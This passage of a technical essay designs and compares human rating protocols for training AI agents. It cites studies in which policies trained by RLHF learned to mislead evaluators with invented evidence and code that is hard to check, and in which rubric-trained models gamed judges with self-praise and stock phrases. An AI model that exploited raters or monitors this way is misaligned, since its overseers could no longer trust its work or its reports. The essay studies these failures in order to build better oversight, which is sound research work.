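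The game with chance is the more relevant test for outcome bias. A van that entered a tunnel came out of another at random, so a good decision could end badly. Asking which path reflected better decision-making should have helped here if wording could make people judge the decision instead of the result. But 61% of choices fitted regret, compared with 66% in the control group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Another question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to move choices towards change in expected return. It moved them significantly towards regret, by a measure that also allows for random errors in people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had chosen the wordings for the original game by a vote among themselves, and this result suggests that designers should test theirs on raters first.

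Raters' answers to a question about decisions also depend on what they think the agent can do. If an agent takes a longer route because it lacks permission to edit a file, a rater who doesn't know this will think it decided badly. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) therefore recommends telling raters about known limitations and showing them examples of the agent's current behaviour. The examples have to be representative, because a designer could push the labels in the direction they want by choosing unusually good or bad ones.

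The wording of the material can affect ratings, as can the wording of the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports a survey in which 15 people rated the harmfulness of two pairs of prompts from 1 to 100. The prompts in each pair meant the same thing, but their average ratings differed by 17.7 points across the two pairs. The difference was statistically significant for only one pair. If wording does affect ratings this much, the effect is harder to control in an agent's trajectory, because the policy writes much of what raters read.

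### What three-move clips leave untested

These experiments show that people can learn to add up the steps of a clip, but nobody measured how much weight they gave to its peak or its end. Most clips were only three moves long, so the last move was a third of the clip and there was only one middle move to overlook. Participants also knew how many points each event was worth. Someone rating a 300-step log has to notice the important steps and decide how good each one is before adding them up, and the training didn't cover either skill.

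Partial return may also be the wrong rule to teach for unfinished work, because it does not account for the state the agent is in when a segment ends. Regret is closer to what a designer wants for such work, but it was the rule that failed to carry over.

No policy had a chance to adapt to the trained raters, because the program calculated its driving from a finished set of labels and the raters never judged the result. A policy that kept training might find the flaws that the lessons didn't cover, much as officials in Olken's audited villages seem to have turned to hiring relatives.

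### Asking raters for reasons

Raters who have to explain a choice might look more carefully before making it. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) collected reasons to give the reward model more to learn from, rather than to make raters more careful. For 350 pairs of clips of a simulated off-road robot, people chose the better clip and ticked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". The reward model learned to predict both the choices and the reasons.

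Nayak and colleagues also tried a smoothing penalty, which discourages the model from giving large rewards or rewards that jump from one step to the next. They trained policies on the task's own reward plus 0.1 or 0.2 times the learned reward. Three annotators then compared the policies' trajectories without knowing which policy produced each one.

| Reward model learned from | Success rate (0.1 / 0.2) | Annotators' preference rate (0.1 / 0.2) |
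|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% / 65.0% | 33.1% / 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% / 68.3% | 65.4% / 66.6% |
| Choices with smoothing | 75.0% / 81.7% | 68.3% / 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons with smoothing | 78.3% / 73.3% | 67.2% / 80.0% |

Reasons helped when there was no smoothing, but smoothing alone did at least as well as reasons alone on both measures. Adding reasons to smoothing raised the success rate at one setting and lowered it at the other. Smoothing needs no extra work from raters, so it makes sense to try it first. It might also limit the effect of a rater's bias towards standout moments, because it penalises the model for putting a large reward on a single step. But the same penalty would apply when a step deserves a large reward, and Nayak and colleagues tested neither possibility.

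This is evidence about trained policies (level 4), but it doesn't show whether giving reasons changes what raters notice, because all four reward models learned from the same choices, made by people who also gave reasons. A designer could test this by asking only half the raters for reasons and running the planted-flaw test on both groups.

Raters' reasons would show more about what they paid attention to if they also had to name the step that decided their choice. A designer could then see whether raters seldom mention the middle, even in trajectories where the worst mistakes, according to the reference score, are there. Lyu and colleagues' interviews suggest that raters can't report what they never noticed, so the steps nobody names need checking.

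## Combining the measures and testing them on trained policies

No single measure deals with every way a rating can go wrong, so most designers will want several. Some measures undo others, so they can't all be used at once. A full replay shows raters the result that another measure hides, and showing a segment without the rest of its trajectory hides links between steps that a replay would reveal. Even if the chosen measures don't conflict, designers need an experiment to find out whether policies trained on the resulting labels behave better.

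### Putting the measures in order

The conflict between replaying the record and hiding the result is the easier one to resolve. Raters lock in their process scores before they see the result, and only then replay the whole record.

Failures that span several segments are harder to catch. Suppose the agent that moves customer records notes in minute 10 that it will convert the dates once the copying is done, and then never does. Raters who see minutes 5 to 10 find a sensible plan, and raters who see minutes 50 to 55 find a tidy check of names and addresses. Every segment earns a decent score even though every date in the new database is wrong. Random checks tend to miss such omissions too, so somebody has to read a random sample of trajectories from start to finish. The share of the sample with such failures is then a fair estimate for the rest.

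Using two measures against the same bias can overcorrect it. If hiding the agent's closing summary already brings the deduction for a late flaw down to the right level, also teaching evaluators about recency bias might make the deduction too small. It is safer to add one measure at a time and repeat the planted-flaw test after each.

Highlights interfere with random checks because a checker who sees deletions highlighted will probably look at them regardless of which steps the software selected. Checkers should therefore work without highlights.

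A workable order is:

1. Before any trajectory exists, the designer fixes the written standard and the weights, and trains the raters.
2. Once a trajectory is complete, the software draws the segments or steps to score.
3. Raters score them without seeing anything later, and the software locks the scores.
4. The same raters then see the result and score it separately.
5. Other raters replay a random sample of whole trajectories and look for omissions, broken links between steps and irreversible harm.

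### What 600 minutes of rater time buys

Step 5 uses time from the same raters as step 3. Suppose a designer has 600 minutes of their time, each trajectory has 100 steps, judging a step takes 18 seconds, and raters recognise 80% of the flaws they view. The raters can do either 20 full replays of 30 minutes each or 200 three-minute checks of ten random steps each. Either way, they view 2,000 steps.

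| | 20 full replays | 200 checks of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed trajectories caught, one flaw in each | 16 | 16 |
| Flawed trajectories caught, five flaws in each | 20 | 69 |
| Single flaws found, five in each trajectory | 80 | 80 |

With one flaw per trajectory, a check has a 10% chance of including the flaw and an 80% chance of recognising it when included, so the checks catch 200 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 16 trajectories. With five flaws, the chance of missing all of them is about 0.92⁵, or 66% (exactly 65.4% when steps are drawn without repetition), so the checks catch 69 trajectories. Both methods find the same number of flaws, but the replays find theirs in 20 trajectories and the checks find theirs in 69. If training penalises each trajectory in which a rater finds a flaw, the checks correct over three times as many trajectories.

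Three minutes per check is optimistic, though, because it leaves no time to read the context of each step. If reading the context doubles the time per check, the designer has time for only 100 checks, which catch 8 trajectories if each has one flaw, or 35 if each has five. Replays then catch more trajectories than checks when flaws are rare, but fewer when they are frequent. With five flaws per trajectory, checks catch more than replays until each check takes a little over ten minutes.

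Checkers may also recognise fewer flaws than someone who has read the whole record. At a recognition rate of 50%, the original 200 checks catch 10 trajectories with one flaw each and 46 with five flaws each. The checks catch hardly any failures like the forgotten dates, however many steps they cover.

Splitting the time equally between replays and three-minute checks catches 16 trajectories if each has one flaw, or about 45 if each has five. With five flaws, that is about a third fewer than checks alone would catch, but the split also provides ten complete readings. I would split the time this way early in a project, when nobody knows what kinds of flaw the policy has, and move time towards checks as the written standard improves.

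### Measuring raters before and after training

The calculation assumes that raters recognise 80% of flaws throughout. Training could lower that figure, because a policy that learns from ratings may learn to produce flaws that raters don't notice. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best template for measuring this effect.

The study used two tasks with known right answers. In one, a language model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests for that problem, 34 on average. People judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from both before and after RLHF. The 35 evaluators of the arguments had three minutes for each, and the ten students who judged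 the programs had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Evaluators didn't know which model had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

Wen and colleagues used three different rewards in training. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one fitted to evaluations by people without a time limit and the other to choices by users of ChatbotArena, a website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a model, so a program rewarded answers that passed the two easiest tests. They chose this rule because their evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests.

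| Reward used in training | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed evaluators | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena users | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, although the share of correct answers barely did. The last column counts only questions that both models got wrong, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the rise. Less effort from evaluators can't explain it either, because they used the full three minutes for both models on the reading task and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). In a further control, models trained with true correctness as the reward got more answers right and misled evaluators far less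 when they were wrong.

The evaluators' comments suggest that training led the model to invent more convincing evidence and contradict itself less. Its programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on their own tests. One such program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the untrained model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the benchmark's. Wen and colleagues warn that spot checks may not reveal the problem because the developers who make them are human too, a weakness that random checks share.

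Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute these numbers in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They reviewed the code and argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. A commenter on the forum version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that Wen defended the setup as realistic, but finds the defence unconvincing.

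The objection is about what caused the errors. If it is right, the table is a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. But the evaluators still approved more of one model's wrong answers than the other's, and the method that detected this remains sound. The programming result was already weak evidence about learning from raters, because its reward didn't use human ratings.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also compared model answers before and after RLHF. The share of answers with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In its marketplace test, all four kinds of misleading language it measured also became more common, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). This result is consistent with the original claim, but it concerns what the model wrote, not how often evaluators were wrong.

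### Designing a closed-loop test

Wen and colleagues compared policies before and after training, with evaluators following the same procedure throughout. A closed-loop test must also vary the rating protocol. None of the work cited here trains matched policies on human labels from different protocols and compares their behaviour, so the following is a design, not a set of results.

The control group of policies learns from one overall rating that raters give after watching each trajectory. Each other group changes one thing, except for a final group that combines the measures. All groups start from the same policy and use the same tasks, type of reward model and amount of training. They should also get the same number of rater-minutes rather than the same number of labels, since a label from a full replay takes ten times as long as one from a three-minute check. The designer assigns raters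 to groups at random and collects new labels throughout training, so that raters judge whatever the policy has learned to do.

At regular checkpoints, each policy attempts a fixed set of tasks that it never trains on. Experts score every step against the written standard without knowing which group the policy belongs to. The analyst averages those scores separately for the ending (say, the last tenth of the steps), standout moments and ordinary steps. The designer has to define standout moments before training, for example as the types of event that raters in a pilot study mention without prompting.

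The table shows invented results on a ten-point scale. Endings and standout moments each make up a tenth of the steps, and the reference score weights all steps equally.

| | Ending | Standout moments | Ordinary steps | Reference score | Rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group before training | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| One overall rating | 9 | 8 | 4 | 4.9 | 8.0 | 3.1 |
| Protocol A | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
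| Protocol B | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 0.2 |

In the control group, ratings rose by three points while ordinary steps got worse, which shows that the policy exploited raters' attention. Protocol B has the smallest gap between rating and reference score, but only because its policy learned almost nothing. Protocol A is the better choice, but a designer who looked only at the gap would pick Protocol B, so the comparison also needs the reference score.

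Each training run counts as one observation, however many trajectories the experts score, because the same chance variation in training affects all the trajectories from a run. If reference scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, then with five runs per protocol, the difference between two protocols' mean scores has a standard error of 0.4 × √(2/5) ≈ 0.25 points. Such a test could reliably detect differences of about 0.7 points but not much smaller ones.

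### Why the test needs repeating

A protocol that passes this test may still fail on the next policy. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, examined this with LLM judges and 35 versions of a coding agent, each running on a different model or configuration. The judges read a bug report and the agent's fix, then said whether the fix worked. Li checked their answers against the project's own tests.

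The same judge's error rate varied with the agent it was judging. GPT-5 mini, for example, accepted 9.5% of one agent's failed fixes and 90% of another's. On the same bugs, judges accepted the failures of stronger agents more often. The correlation between an agent's success rate and the rate at which judges accepted its failures averaged 0.82 across three judges, and 0.94 in a follow-up with eight versions of a different agent on the same bugs. Judges accepted failures by the better half of the original agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than failures by the other half.

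This pattern comes from comparing finished agents, not from an experiment that made one policy stronger, and no human raters took part. The tests are also sometimes wrong. When another language model reviewed a sample of the failures that most judges had accepted, it disputed the tests' verdict in 23% of cases, though no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Still, the finding gives a designer reason to treat a recognition rate of 80% as depending on the agent whose flaws the rater is looking for, as well as on the rater.

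A designer also can't measure the judge's errors once and correct for them afterwards, because the error rates can differ between policies. Suppose an old and a new policy both succeed 60% of the time. The judge accepts 90% of the successes of either policy, but 50% of the old policy's failures and 60% of the new one's. It reports success rates of 74% and 78%. Correcting both figures with the old policy's error rates gives 60% for the old policy and (0.78 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 70% for the new one, so the correction increases the spurious gain from 4 points to 10. In Li's data, this kind of correction raised the average error of comparisons between versions from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

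Mixing trajectories with known scores into raters' work doesn't solve this either. It can show whether raters have changed, but not whether behaviour missing from the set causes new errors. Each test therefore needs many fresh reference scores for the current policy. Li calculates that if two versions get different results on a quarter of tasks, detecting a five-point difference in their success rates takes about 780 tasks with reference labels for both. Using an LLM judge's verdicts as well would reduce this only to about 610.

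One experiment randomly varied whether judges saw the agent's final message along with its fix. The three estimates of the message's effect on acceptance of failed fixes were −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, all consistent with no effect. So hiding the agent's own report, which I earlier called a dangerous leak, may achieve little with LLM judges that read short fixes. The experiment didn't test long trajectories or human judges.

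The other is a warning that the reference can be incomplete. In a set of customer-service conversations about retail orders, the benchmark's reward put one agent 9 points behind its rival, while GPT-6 Sol as judge put it 17.8 points ahead. Nearly a third of the judge's rejections of the rival's conversations that the reward had counted as successful cited a rule against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. The rival broke this rule constantly, but the reward didn't reflect that because it was based only on the final state of the database. A closed-loop test that used this reward as its reference would count it as an error when the judge enforced a rule the company had written.

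### Why the first and last checkpoints aren't enough

Scoring a policy at every training step takes more work than scoring it only before and after training, but it can show when reward hacking begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a four-billion-parameter model trained on a clean score from an LLM judge plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature, such as self-praise. The two parts were logged separately, so the gap between rewarded and clean scores was visible at every step. The study dated the start of exploitation to the point where both this gap and the share of high-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds.

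Exploitation appeared in six of the eight combinations of feature and task, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. In one of these runs it started at step 116, but the auditing agent mentioned earlier, which compared little more than the first and last checkpoints, put the start at step 631, the end of the run. A designer who made the same mistake couldn't tell a protocol that failed early from one that held for most of training, and wouldn't know which earlier checkpoint was still good.

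Both policies that learned to praise themselves started doing so after step 450, so a test that ended at step 400 would have missed this. A protocol that shows no exploitation during a test may only have delayed it, so the test should run at least as long as the real training will.

The features that policies exploited early were mostly those that already accompanied good answers. On the instruction-following task, the odds of a favoured word appearing were about the same in good and bad answers (a ratio of 1.09), and the policy began exploiting it at step 116. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers (0.53), and the policy began exploiting it at step 478. Polished endings usually accompany good work, so I infer that raters' preference for them might be among the first things a policy exploits. None of the runs rewarded a strong ending as such, but some rewarded closing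 phrases like "feel free to ask", which the policy learned to add.

The same setup can also check whether a closed-loop test would detect the problem it is designed to detect. The designer adds a bonus for strong endings to a clean step-by-step score, trains a policy on the sum and runs the three-part measurement. The measurement works if it shows that endings improved and ordinary steps didn't. If it doesn't detect the effect of this deliberate bonus, a null result with human raters would be uninformative. This check needs only reference scores, not raters.

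### What would count for or against each measure

Before seeing any results, the designer should write down what each possible result would mean. Every comparison in the table is with the control group at equal rater-minutes.

| Measure | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Segment labels adjusted for length | Ordinary steps improve more, and trajectories get no longer | The agent adds filler, or segments score well in trajectories that fail as a whole |
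| Hidden outcome | Decisions improve, and tasks succeed at least as often | Plans look better to raters but succeed less often, as in RLHS |
| Full replay | Ordinary steps improve more, even though raters label fewer trajectories | Only endings improve, or records grow until raters skim them |
| Random checks | Flaws become rarer even in steps that the written standard doesn't cover | Flaws move into omissions or into types of step that checkers pass |
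| Rater training | Ordinary steps keep improving late in training | Labels agree better with experts, but policies behave as before |

Two of these comparisons need extra groups. MONA changed how training credits later rewards, so a designer who both hides outcomes and adopts that rule can't tell which change helped without also testing each separately. Random audits failed in some training runs because of how the algorithm scaled the penalty, so a test of random checks also needs a group in which every step is checked under the same penalty. A poor result counts against random checks only if the penalty works in that group.

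The combined protocol should have to beat the best single measure, not just the control group. Otherwise, the extra measures take up rater time without adding any benefit. The control group's result may matter most, because if that group improves as much on ordinary steps as on endings and standout moments, raters' habits did no detectable harm on that task and the designer can keep the simple rating.
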